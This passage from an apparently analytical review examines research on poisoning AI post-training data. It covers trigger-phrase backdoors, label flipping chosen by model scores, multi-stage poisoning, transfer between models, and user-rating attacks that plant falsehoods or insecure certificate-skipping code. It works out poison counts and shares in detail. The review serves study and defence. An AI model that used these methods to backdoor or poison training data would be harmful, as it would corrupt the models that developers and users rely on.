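A model "prefers" a response here if it gives that response a higher probability than the other one in the pair, even if both probabilities are tiny. Suppose a model would write the attacker's response once in a million tries and the rejected one four times. If DPO changes these chances to two in a million and one in a million, the preference has reversed, but the model will still write something else almost every time. DPO can also lower both probabilities, as long as the rejected response's falls further. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the attacker's text, and Wu and colleagues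 suggest that this may be why their attacks through it worked much better.

Their test can't confirm this explanation, because it compares training pairs with new prompts. The models may have memorised which response won in each poisoned pair without learning a general preference for criticism of AI. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have to check which response the models prefer in new pairs. They also trained each model only once and adjusted a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. The difference between 30% and 7% is therefore poor evidence that larger models are safer.

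Other DPO attacks have lost much less. In experiments that Sanderson and colleagues published in June 2026, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs made a small model comply with every harmful test request that contained the trigger. Their trigger was a fixed phrase, which may be easier to learn than a topic that can appear in any wording. The behaviour was also simpler, since the model only had to stop refusing.

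### Small doses at several stages

Sanderson and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an attacker poisons more than one stage of post-training. They used three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The attacker could replace examples in the developer's data but did not tailor the trigger phrase to the model.

Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data made a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Subsequent DPO or PPO on clean preference data brought the rate back to nearly zero. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the later training had removed the backdoor. But the backdoor returned when the preference data included a small amount of poisoned data containing the same phrase.

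The table gives results for the smallest Qwen3 model after fine-tuning followed by DPO. The pair counts assume the researchers used all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 training conversations according to the figures in Rando and Tramèr.

| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 180 (4% of refusals) | none | up to 180 | 0% |
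| 90 (2%) | about 210 (0.5%) | about 300 | 60.8% |
| about 23 (0.5%) | about 425 (1%) | about 450 | 100% |
| none | about 640 (1.5%) | about 640 | 92.8% |
| none | about 850 (2%) | about 850 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two doses of poison additive, because 0.5% at one stage and 1% at the other worked better than 1.5% in DPO alone. The split attack also used fewer examples, about 450 against 640. But "additive" is a loose description, because poisoning the fine-tuning data achieved nothing unless the attacker also poisoned the preference data. It reduced the number of poisoned preference pairs the attacker needed.

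With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data did not work. Even with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned, the attack success rate stayed near zero unless the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. Poisoning both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest Qwen3 model, even at 10% poisoning. A round of DPO on clean data between fine-tuning and PPO also suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor, and poisoning the reward model's data did not restore it.

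These results suggest that an attacker who can reach only the preference data may need to poison more than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr reported. For simplicity, they had left their poison in the fine-tuning data as well. They say that the attack also works with unpoisoned fine-tuning data, and the two teams used different models and settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

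Poisoned data from unrelated attackers adds up much less. The researchers gave Llama 3 one trigger phrase in the fine-tuning data and a different one in the DPO data, each at a 1% poisoning rate. A clean reward model then scored its answers to harmful requests, with lower scores meaning more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 with neither phrase in the prompt, 0.44 with the fine-tuning phrase and −5.23 with the DPO phrase. Using both phrases gave about the same result as the DPO phrase alone.

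An attacker must use the same trigger in several training stages to benefit from all of them. Someone who contributes a public preference dataset may be able to do this with a single upload, because developers often use the preferred responses for fine-tuning and the pairs for the next stage.

### Model size, triggers and the size of the dose

The studies so far covered only a few models each. For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 21 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same poisoned data, mostly with DPO. In their main attack, they altered 3% of the Anthropic pairs. They added a short, ordinary question to the end of each prompt as a trigger and used GPT-4o mini to edit the preferred response so that it mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The attacker could modify existing pairs but knew nothing about the model that would be trained on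 them.

The researchers measured how much more often each model mentioned the target when the trigger was present after poisoned training than after honest training. Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5 with 9 billion parameters to 82 points for Qwen1.5 with 14 billion.

Model size explained little of the difference between models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the largest, but it did not rise steadily with size. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. Results for a single model also depended heavily on the target. With the same share of poison, the smaller Llama 2 mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often.

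Changing the trigger could matter as much as changing the model. Llama 3 mentioned Tesla about 6 percentage points more often when the trigger was the ordinary question, and 94 points more often when it was a phrase unrelated to the conversation. An attacker who can't see the target model can't predict which result to expect, so the poison share that worked in one experiment doesn't reliably indicate how much another attack would need.

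Fu and colleagues also ran a label-flip attack with a trigger on 3,098 pairs, or 5%, of UltraFeedback, another public dataset. When the trigger was present, the models' helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points according to an automated scorer, but their honesty fell by 12 points at most. In a similar attack on Anthropic's data, the researchers compared DPO with rDPO, a variant designed to cope with wrong labels, and IPO, another variant. The average damage was 30 points with DPO, 29 with rDPO and 23 with IPO. The small difference between DPO and rDPO fits the earlier distinction between careless and deliberate mislabelling.

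Finally, they varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their own fitted line for Llama 3 and Tesla suggests otherwise:

| Poison share | Answers that mention Tesla, according to the fitted line |
|---|---|
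| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so the effect is very small at low doses and then climbs steeply. The line is only a rough summary, since the corresponding formula for Llama 3 and Trump gives an impossible mention rate of over 100% when 3% of the data is poisoned. But for Tesla at least, an attacker who poisoned 0.1% of the data would have had almost no effect.

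### Share or count

All these results give the amount of poisoned data as a share of the dataset, but the dataset stayed the same size within each experiment. Doubling the share therefore also doubled the number of poisoned pairs, so we can't tell whether the share or the number mattered. The distinction matters little for a dataset of 42,500 pairs, but it could determine whether an attack is feasible against a developer with a million pairs.

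Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the data, for training data other than preference pairs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. The attacker could write whole documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 such documents, but none did with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

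They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

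The clean data in the fine-tuning experiments consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions, so the experiments show that a large amount of unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor. Because the number of honest refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, the experiments did not test what would happen if the developer added many more examples on the attacker's own subject.

Nobody seems to have run this test on preference data. Souly and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that earlier studies of poisoning in post-training, including those by Rando and Tramèr and by Fu and colleagues, had not looked at how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. In the two 2026 studies described above, Sanderson and colleagues varied the amount of poison in datasets of a fixed size, and Wu and colleagues used a single share of poisoned data in their DPO test.

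The older experiments give two weak and conflicting hints about whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO twice over data with 3% poison, which exposed the chatbot to as many poisoned prompts as one pass at 6%. The backdoor appeared but was weaker than after one pass at 5%, and they take this as a sign that the share matters more. However, the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the reward model had been trained on fewer poisoned comparisons than in the 5% run.

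The slight evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the data comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues. They inserted 3,500 pairs into the Reddit data and 2,000 into the Anthropic data, and the resulting reward models were similarly poisoned, although the share was more than four times as high in the Anthropic data. But a reward model trained on the clean Reddit data already preferred most of the attacker's responses, so the attack had less to change there.

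The voting arithmetic from the previous section suggests that the effect of dataset size depends on the kind of attack. Honest annotators never use a secret trigger, so no honest comparison contradicts the poisoned pairs that contain it, however large the dataset. The number of poisoned pairs should therefore matter most, as it did for Souly and colleagues. For an attack without a trigger, the attacker should need more poisoned pairs in a larger dataset only if it includes more honest comparisons on the attacker's subject. These predictions come from simple models and might fail under PPO. If the trigger appears in only a tiny fraction of prompts, the chatbot may seldom produce the harmful answers that the reward model would score highly.

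The 5% figure corresponds to about 2,100 poisoned conversations in a dataset of 42,500 pairs. If a developer had a million pairs instead, an attacker would need 50,000 poisoned pairs if success depends on their share of the data, but still only about 2,100 if it depends on their number. At three minutes per pair, that is 2,500 hours of work in the first case and about 105 in the second. Language models can now write the text for very little money, as they did in several of these experiments, but the attacker still has to get the pairs into the dataset. An annotator who supplied 1% of the million pairs would contribute 10,000, which is almost five times what the attacker needs if the number matters, but only a fifth of what they need if the share matters.

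If an attack's success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, a developer who collects twice as much honest data doubles the number of poisoned pairs the attacker needs. If it depends on the count, extra data offers no protection and makes the poisoned pairs harder to find by spot checks. A random sample of 500 pairs would contain about 25 poisoned ones at a share of 5%, but only about one if there were 2,100 poisoned pairs in a dataset of a million.

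## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

The attackers in the previous section differed in their goals, models and datasets as well as in what they knew, so comparing them doesn't show how much their knowledge mattered. The usual labels don't help much either, because "black-box" can describe an attacker who has read the whole training set but doesn't know the model, or one who knows the model but none of the data. We should expect these two to get different results.

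Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. They designed the scheme for classifiers, which sort items into categories, but it carries over to preference data:

- Features are the properties of an item that the model takes into account. Anyone can read the words of a response, but the numbers a reward model uses to represent them are hidden unless the developer started from a published model.
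- Algorithm means the training method and its settings, such as whether the developer uses DPO or a reward model, and how many times training passes over the data.
- Instances are the training examples the attacker has seen. Someone who contributes to a public preference dataset can read all of it, an annotator sees only the assigned pairs, and a chatbot user sees almost nothing.
- Leverage is what the attacker can alter. A voter controls a label, while a dataset contributor controls whole pairs.

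Leverage is a power rather than a kind of knowledge, but it determines how much the attacker can do with the other three.

### Why a poor substitute misleads the attacker

Suciu and colleagues tested the scheme with a poisoning attack called StingRay, which tries to get one chosen item misclassified. To make a malicious Android app pass as harmless, for example, the attacker adds some of its features to harmless apps that resemble it and gets those apps into the training data, where the developer correctly labels them harmless. The malware detector then learns to treat those features as less suspicious. The attacker can't see the real detector, so they test the poisoned apps on a substitute model and stop adding more once the substitute misclassifies the malicious app.

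The researchers ran the attack on a neural network that recognises objects in small photographs, allowing at most 64 poisoned images per attack. They also ran it on a version of Drebin, a linear malware detector with 545,333 features, allowing at most 0.5% poison. Each cell in the table gives two success rates, both as shares of all attempts. The first is the rate on the attacker's substitute. The second is the rate on the real model when the attacker launches only the attacks that worked on the substitute.

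| What the attacker lacks | Image classifier: expected / real | Malware detector: expected / real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% / 70% | 50% / 50% |
| Some of the features | 84–87% / 63–71% | 77–79% / 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 75–83% / 65–67% | 38–42% / 33–35% |
| Part of the training data | 73% / 68% | 69% / 27% |
| The real training data, some or all of it replaced by similar data | 70–82% / 62–69% | 36–53% / 21–29% |
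| The power to alter some features | 80–83% / 70–78% | 32% / 32% |

The attacker who knew least about the malware detector expected the highest success rate. This attacker knew 20% of the features and estimated that the attack worked in 79% of cases, but it actually worked in 3%. A fully informed attacker correctly estimated a success rate of 50%.

As a simplified example, suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app with a total above zero. The target app has ten features, each with a weight of 1, so it scores 10. An attacker who knows only two of those features builds a substitute detector that gives the app a score of 2. The attacker stops adding poison once that score drops below zero. The same poison lowers the real score by only a little over 2 points, so the real detector still flags the app.

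Missing data causes a similar error. The attacker who had a tenth of the malware detector's training data expected 69% and got 27%. The real model may have been trained on honest examples that counteract the poison but are missing from the substitute model's smaller training set.

Missing knowledge hurt the attacker much less on the image classifier, where the actual success rate never fell below 62%. Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping the network's architecture secret gives little protection. Even the fully informed attacker somewhat overestimated the attack's success on this classifier, because training involves chance, such as the order in which the model processes the examples.

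Limited leverage had a different effect. An attacker who knew everything about the malware detector but could alter only about 40% of the features succeeded less often (32% instead of 50%), but could tell in advance which attacks would fail. The difference in success rates was much larger for a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, at 63% in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

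These were small classifiers from 2018, so we can't assume the percentages hold for chatbots, but the mechanism should carry over. An attacker who tests false preference pairs on a small borrowed reward model may see its ranking reverse and conclude that the attack works, even though the developer's model has learned other features that favor the honest answer. The attacker can't find this out until the developer has trained and released the model, and may not find out even then, because a failed attack looks the same as one the developer filtered out.

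### Longer answers from well-chosen flips

The simplest way to measure how much knowledge helps an attacker is to compare flipping preference labels at random with flipping labels chosen using information about the data or the model. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with RankPoison, an attack that makes a chatbot's answers longer. Chatbot services commonly charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so longer answers cost more.

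RankPoison assumes an attacker who has the whole dataset and a reward model trained on its honest labels. It chooses labels to flip in three steps:

1. Find the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response.
2. Use the honest reward model to discard pairs in which it scores the two responses very differently, since flipping those would damage the chatbot's safety training.
3. From the remaining pairs, take those with the largest difference in length.

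The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a publicly available safety dataset of 330,000 pairs, trained a reward model on the altered data, and used PPO to train a chatbot based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random among the pairs that passed the first step.

| | Honest data | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
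| Answers longer than the honestly trained model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers, according to a separate classifier | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison therefore lengthened the average answer about twice as much as random flips did. Because both attacks poisoned 5% of the data, we can't tell from this comparison how much less poison an attacker with RankPoison's knowledge would need. If length grew in proportion to the number of flips, the random attacker would need about 11% to match RankPoison, but the PoisonBench results suggest that effects can rise much more steeply.

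The "random" attacker also has some knowledge, because the first step requires knowing which response is longer and which one annotators preferred. An annotator can see both lengths and supplies the preference. The third step also needs only lengths, though the attacker has to compare them across many pairs. Only the second step, which is meant to limit the damage to safety, needs the reward model. Wang and colleagues changed the second and third steps together in this comparison, but the design suggests that most of the extra length came from choosing pairs with large length differences, which takes no knowledge of the model. If so, the reward model mainly helped the attacker go unnoticed.

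### Gradients against simple similarity

A team with some of the same members studied a more specific goal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, considered an attacker who wants the reward model to score certain target responses higher, or lower, than the alternatives. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels but can't change any text. (This is a different paper from the 2026 benchmark study by another Wu and colleagues.)

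The experiments compared two ways of choosing which preference labels to flip. One uses gradients to estimate how each label affects the target's final score. Labels are discrete, so this method treats them as continuous numbers during the search, then rounds them to valid labels. It also needs a compact numerical representation of the responses, which can come from a reward model trained on clean data. The other method ranks pairs by their similarity to the target and flips the labels of the closest ones. Similarity can be measured by the distance between the raw inputs, the distance between a model's representations of them, or the difference in reward.

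The experiments compared a gradient method with simple similarity methods on safety data for a LLaMA-7B reward model, two kinds of simulated control task, and product recommendations. In many cases the best attack came close to 100% success with 1% to 10% of the data poisoned, and on the safety data 0.3% was enough. The similarity methods often did about as well as the gradient method and sometimes much better, but neither approach was best in every case.

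In these tests, the attacker needs to know which honest pairs are near the target, but often doesn't need the gradients. This fits the voting arithmetic, where the number of false labels needed depends on the number of honest comparisons about the same subject. It also helps explain why 0.3% was enough, since the attacker only wanted to change the scores of particular responses.

Wu and colleagues treat knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data separately, which comes close to the FAIL scheme. But their attacker who knows only part of the data can also modify only that part, so any drop in success in that setting reflects both less knowledge and less ability to change the data.

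### Letting an honest model pick the pairs

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how much less poison an attacker needs when they know more. The researchers used the 42,537 Anthropic pairs that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned, but trained with DPO. In their main attack, they added a trigger to the end of the prompts in selected pairs and flipped the labels.

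Their informed attacker first trains a model with DPO on the honest data and computes its DPO scores for both responses in each pair. The attacker then flips the labels on the pairs where the preferred response outscores the rejected one by the most. These are the pairs where honest training most strongly favoured the annotators' choice.

In the log-linear model from the mathematical section, this gap equals

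β (w_honest − w_start) · d

where the *w*s are the weights after and before honest training and *d* is the feature difference between the two responses. A large gap means that the pair's arrow is long or points in the direction in which honest training moved the weights. Flipping it pushes training back along that direction.

GPT-4 rated how harmful the poisoned models' answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters after five passes over the data.

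| Poison share | Flips chosen at random | Flips chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, 0.5% of the data (about 212 pairs) chosen by score did as much damage as 4% (about 1,700 pairs) chosen at random, an eightfold reduction in the data needed. Other results show a smaller reduction. After two passes, 0.5% chosen by score was barely better than random, and it took 1% to match the random attacker's 4%. Ratings from a separate, unpoisoned reward model also suggest a reduction closer to fourfold after five passes. The numbers are noisy; for example, the random attack appears to do less harm at 5% than at 4%. With another model, Mistral 7B, 0.5% had a modest effect and 1% a strong one.

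The advantage may not extend to PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that Rando and Tramèr tried a similar approach, flipping the pairs with the largest reward gap, and found that it didn't make their attack more efficient. An attacker who doesn't know which training method the developer uses therefore can't tell whether careful selection will help.

Without a trigger, the attacker's knowledge reduced the number of flips needed by much less. On Mistral, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random removes all the information in them, since the preferred response is then equally likely to be the safer or the more harmful one. Flipping 25% would still have meant corrupting over 10,000 pairs. Even random flips with a trigger worked better than flips chosen by score without one.

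More detailed knowledge did not improve on the simple score. Ranking pairs by how far their gradients pointed along the average gradient worked better than random selection but worse than that score. Using gradients to narrow down a set already chosen by score either made no difference or weakened the attack. On Mistral with 1% of the data poisoned, this narrowing lowered the harm score after five passes from 4.57 to 2.82.

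An annotator would find this method hard to use. One who labels a random 1% of the pairs, about 425, would see only about two of the 212 most valuable pairs. The annotator would also have to choose labels before the honest dataset existed, when no one could yet train a model on it to compute the scores. The method suits someone who takes a finished public dataset, flips labels in it and uploads the altered copy.

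### Attacks built on a different model

An outsider who wants to use a score to choose which preference labels to flip usually has to compute it with a substitute model. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked whether different models would choose the same pairs. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of their top-scoring 0.5% of pairs in common. Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

An overlap of 22% is far above the 0.5% expected by chance, but an attacker using a substitute model would still miss about four in five of the target's most valuable pairs. The overlap also suggests that an attacker could not find the best pairs simply by reading for obviously harmful responses. If those were the best pairs, the three models should have agreed much more.

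Low overlap doesn't prove that the attack would fail, because flips chosen with Mistral could still damage Llama 2 more than random flips would. Testing this requires choosing the pairs with one model, training another model on the flipped data, and comparing the damage with that from the same number of random flips.

Earlier research on classifiers gives some idea of what to expect. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that whether an attack built on a substitute works on the real model depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the real model is and how complex the substitute is. The attacker controls only the choice of substitute.

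Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, built poison with a substitute model and trained other models on it, all of which answer questions about pictures. Their attacker contributes preference pairs whose text and labels are correct. In one example, the picture shows a green traffic light, the preferred response calls it green and the rejected one calls it red. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels, which people are unlikely to notice, so that training on the picture pushes the model towards calling red lights green. To calculate these changes, the attacker needs the weights of the model the developer starts from.

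With that knowledge, the researchers added roughly 250 poisoned pairs, or 2%, to about 12,300 honest ones and trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on them. The model then called red lights green in 98% of tests. The researchers also reused the pictures built for this model to train three other models.

| Attacker's goal | Model the attack was built on | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | InternVL3.5, 8 billion | InternVL3.5, 1 billion |
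|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden | 79.8% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| Call red cars blue | 66.5% | 15.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Call red traffic lights green | 98.0% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 59.0% |

The success rate without the altered pixels was at most 0.5%, so the attack transferred, but it lost between 40% and 84% of its success rate. An attacker who tested only on the substitute would have greatly overestimated the attack's success, much as with the malware detector. Jian and Yang don't give the poison share for the transfer test, so a different share could explain part of the drop.

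Choosing a substitute model from the target's family didn't help. The larger Qwen model was no easier to attack than the InternVL models, and the small InternVL model was the most vulnerable on two of the three goals.

This attack depends on tiny details of how a model processes pixels, which may differ between models more than the meaning of a sentence does. False text pairs could therefore transfer better between models. Baumgärtner and colleagues mostly succeeded without access to the target model, but the large differences between models in PoisonBench show that text poison built without that access isn't reliable either.

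### Which knowledge is worth having

The table puts the results on preference data together. The harm ratings are GPT-4's, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Poison share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers, PPO (Wang and colleagues) | Which response is longer, and the honest label | 5% | 57% of answers longer than the honest model's |
| | Also the whole dataset and an honest reward model | 5% | 73% of answers longer |
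| Change the scores of target responses (Wu and colleagues) | Which pairs are close to the target, or the model's gradients | 0.3% | Nearly 100% success in the best case |
| Harmful answers with a trigger, DPO on Llama 2 (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Nothing about which pairs matter | 4% | Harm rating of 3.43 |
| | An honestly trained model's score for every pair | 0.5% | Harm rating of 3.42 |
| Harmful answers without a trigger, DPO on Mistral (same study) | Nothing about which pairs matter | 50% | About equal to the next row |
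| | An honestly trained model's score for every pair | 25% | About equal to the previous row |
| Call red lights green, DPO (Jian and Yang) | The starting model's weights | 2% | 98% success |
| | The weights of a different model | Not given | 41–59% success |

An attacker benefits most from knowing which honest pairs matter most for their goal. In the DPO experiments with a trigger, this knowledge reduced the amount of poison needed by a factor of about four to eight. To get it, the attacker must be able to read the dataset, and for the full reduction they probably also need a model that ranks the pairs much as the target model would.

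Exact gradients seem to be the least useful thing for an attacker to know. Attacks based on simple similarity often did as well as gradient-based ones in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and attacks based on a single score did better in Pathmanathan and colleagues'. The pixel attack, however, can't work without gradients. Random pixel changes of the same size succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

Being able to falsify labels can make up for not knowing the model's weights. Jian and Yang also tried reversing the labels on ordinary pictures of the target, without altering any pixels. This succeeded 83.8%, 64.0% and 98.5% of the time on the three goals, almost the same as the pixel attack, which requires the model's weights but keeps every label correct. But false labels are easier for a reviewer to notice.

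Attackers who could write a trigger into the prompts had to poison only a few percent of the data or less, rather than tens of percent. No kind of knowledge made as big a difference. An attack with a trigger has a narrower effect, since it changes the model's behaviour only for people who use the trigger. But an outsider who could either learn more about the model or gain control over the prompts would probably do better with the prompts.

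## Experiments with attackers who are ordinary users

In the experiments so far, control over the prompts mattered more than any knowledge of the model, and a chatbot user already has that control. But the user doesn't write the responses, so an attacker who wants to teach a chatbot a falsehood through ratings first has to get the chatbot to state it.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker cannot supply false answers. It studied instruction data, meaning tasks paired with answers, which developers were partly collecting from users. The attacker wanted a model to classify any text that mentioned James Bond as positive, however hostile. The researchers put 100 poisoned examples into a training set of about 5,000 and trained a model with 3 billion parameters. When the attacker could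 attach false answers, the model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond. When every answer had to be correct, as if the developer had written it, the rate fell to 55.6%. Using 400 poisoned examples with correct answers raised it only to 77.6%.

Correct examples could do harm because the researchers chose barely positive texts that repeated the name and that a substitute model classified as negative. Training corrects such errors strongly, and part of the correction makes the model associate the name with positive texts. With false answers, the same method made a model treat the phrase "this talentless actor" as a sign of a positive text.

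A user who rates responses has more freedom in one respect, since the rating doesn't have to be correct. But the user first has to get the model to produce a false response, which is difficult.

### Rewarding a falsehood the model was asked to state

In the attack that Hilel and colleagues published in July 2025, the attacker uses a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to produce an honest statement or a false one, for example by asking it to pick one of the two at random. The attacker gives the false statement a thumbs-up and the honest one a thumbs-down, hoping that training on these ratings will also change the model's answers to ordinary questions about the subject.

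A simplified calculation shows why both statements should be likely. Suppose the model makes the false statement with probability *q* and the honest one the rest of the time, and measure the false statement's lead by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. At the start of KTO training, a thumbs-up on the false statement pushes this lead up in proportion to 1 − *q*, because a response that is already nearly certain has little room to rise. A thumbs-down on the honest statement pushes the lead up in proportion to *q*. The attacker gives a thumbs-up in a fraction *q* of conversations and a thumbs-down in the others, so the average push from one conversation is proportional to

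q (1 − q) + (1 − q) q = 2q (1 − q)

The push peaks at 0.5, when *q* is one half. If the model made the false statement only once in 100 conversations, the push would be about 0.02, and the attacker would need roughly 25 times as many conversations as at the peak.

Training on one prompt tends to affect the answers to others with similar content, so the learned preference could carry over to ordinary questions. But the attack prompt is strange, and the model might learn to favour the false statement only after that prompt, which no other user will type. In a second version of the attack, the researchers included the ordinary question in the attack prompt to make the two more similar.

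### What control of the response is worth

Hilel and colleagues tested the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model. They trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated responses, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and 1,800 came from the UltraFeedback dataset. The poisoned responses contained claims about invented things, including an African jungle animal called a wag. The researchers asked the model questions with two possible answers and counted a success whenever it gave the false answer a higher probability than the honest one.

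| What the attacker could do | Questions on which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 5% |
| Write the prompt and rate the response | 51% |
| The same, with the ordinary question added to the prompt | 65% |
| Write the prompt, the response and the rating | 97% |

Measured from the 5% starting point, the attacker who could only prompt and rate had half to two-thirds of the effect of the attacker who wrote the responses. The model's general abilities hardly changed. It scored 63.2% on a short general-knowledge test before training, 62.9% after the attack with full control, and around 60% after the other two attacks.

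The July 2025 text gives the starting point as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another. The 0.05% is probably a mistake, since 0.05 is 5% written as a proportion and the later version of the paper gives 5%.

A model that chose at random would score 50% on these questions. A rise from 5% to 51% is therefore a large move away from the honest answers, but it doesn't show a consistent preference for the false ones. Some of the successes may also come from memorised sentences. The paper describes separate training and test sets, but the configuration files in its appendix use the same list of invented facts for both.

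The simulation also differed from the attack in that a script assembled the poisoned records and filled in the false statement as the response. The experiment therefore assumed that a model would make this statement when prompted. The researchers tested this assumption in the later version, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026. According to their conference poster, Zephyr made the false statement 68% of the time, Qwen2.5 about 47% and OpenAI's GPT-5 43%. The push per conversation is largest when a model makes the false statement half the time and the honest one the other half. If the models made the honest statement whenever they didn't make the false one, all three rates would give at least 87% of that maximum.

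This answers the objection for the first step of the attack. It gives no evidence that ratings would change GPT-5, because outsiders can't run OpenAI's training.

### False news and insecure code

An invented animal is an easy subject for poisoning because the model has little to unlearn and no honest user asks about it. Hilel and colleagues also tried four false financial headlines about Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination.

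| Ordinary examples | False answer preferred, no poison | False answer preferred, 1,000 poisoned examples | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% |

Even without poisoning, Zephyr preferred the false headline in about three out of ten questions. The researchers attributed this to Zephyr being a small model that often hallucinates.

Adding 8,000 ordinary examples cut the poison share by almost three-quarters but reduced the rise in false answers only from 58 percentage points to 41. The number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than their share, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments with other training data. But the extra ordinary data did weaken the attack, so the researchers' statement on their poster that ordinary data does not deplete the effect is too strong for these two rows.

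The ordinary data was also unusually weak at counteracting the attack. Zephyr's makers had already trained the model on UltraFeedback, so training on those examples again should change it very little, as Hilel and colleagues note. New ratings from real users would counteract the attack more strongly, especially if they rewarded accurate answers about the Federal Reserve. Like Souly and colleagues' experiments, this one doesn't test honest data on the attacker's subject.

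The third test concerned computer code. A program that connects to a website normally checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. The attacker wanted the model to switch off this check in code that connects to a cryptocurrency exchange, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. Afterwards it preferred the insecure code in 53% of the test questions, compared with 0% to 3% without the attack. The researchers conclude that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift a model's behaviour, although this test used 2,000.

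### Preferring a falsehood and stating it

In all these tests, the researchers supplied two answers and compared the probabilities the model gave them. But a model can give the attacker's answer the higher probability and still seldom generate it, as in Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment.

The later version of the *LLM Hypnosis* paper includes open-ended tests. An attacker who wrote the responses still succeeded 93% of the time, but attackers limited to prompts and ratings did far worse. Their attacks with false facts and false news failed at the usual dataset sizes, and poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 examples brought the success rate to only 16%. The researchers' poster lists success rates of 11% for the fictional subject and 8% for false news, both with a large amount of training data.

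In open conversation, the attack lost most of its effect when the attacker could no longer control the response. The loss was much smaller on the two-option questions.

Insecure code was an exception, with a success rate of 60% in the open-ended test. This may be because the attack changes only one setting in a program the model can already write, whereas a false fact has to replace the whole answer. If so, a malicious user is more likely to succeed at making small changes to what a chatbot already does than at teaching it false information. But the researchers tried only one security flaw, so the difference may have more to do with that example than with code in general.

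In the later version, the researchers also respond to the criticism that the first used only KTO. They write in the abstract that the effects persist under DPO, but the DPO results are weak, at 11% and 5%.

### Whether one user is enough

According to Hilel and colleagues, "a single unprivileged user" can cause lasting changes to a model that affect everyone who uses it. Whether this is true depends on how the attack scales.

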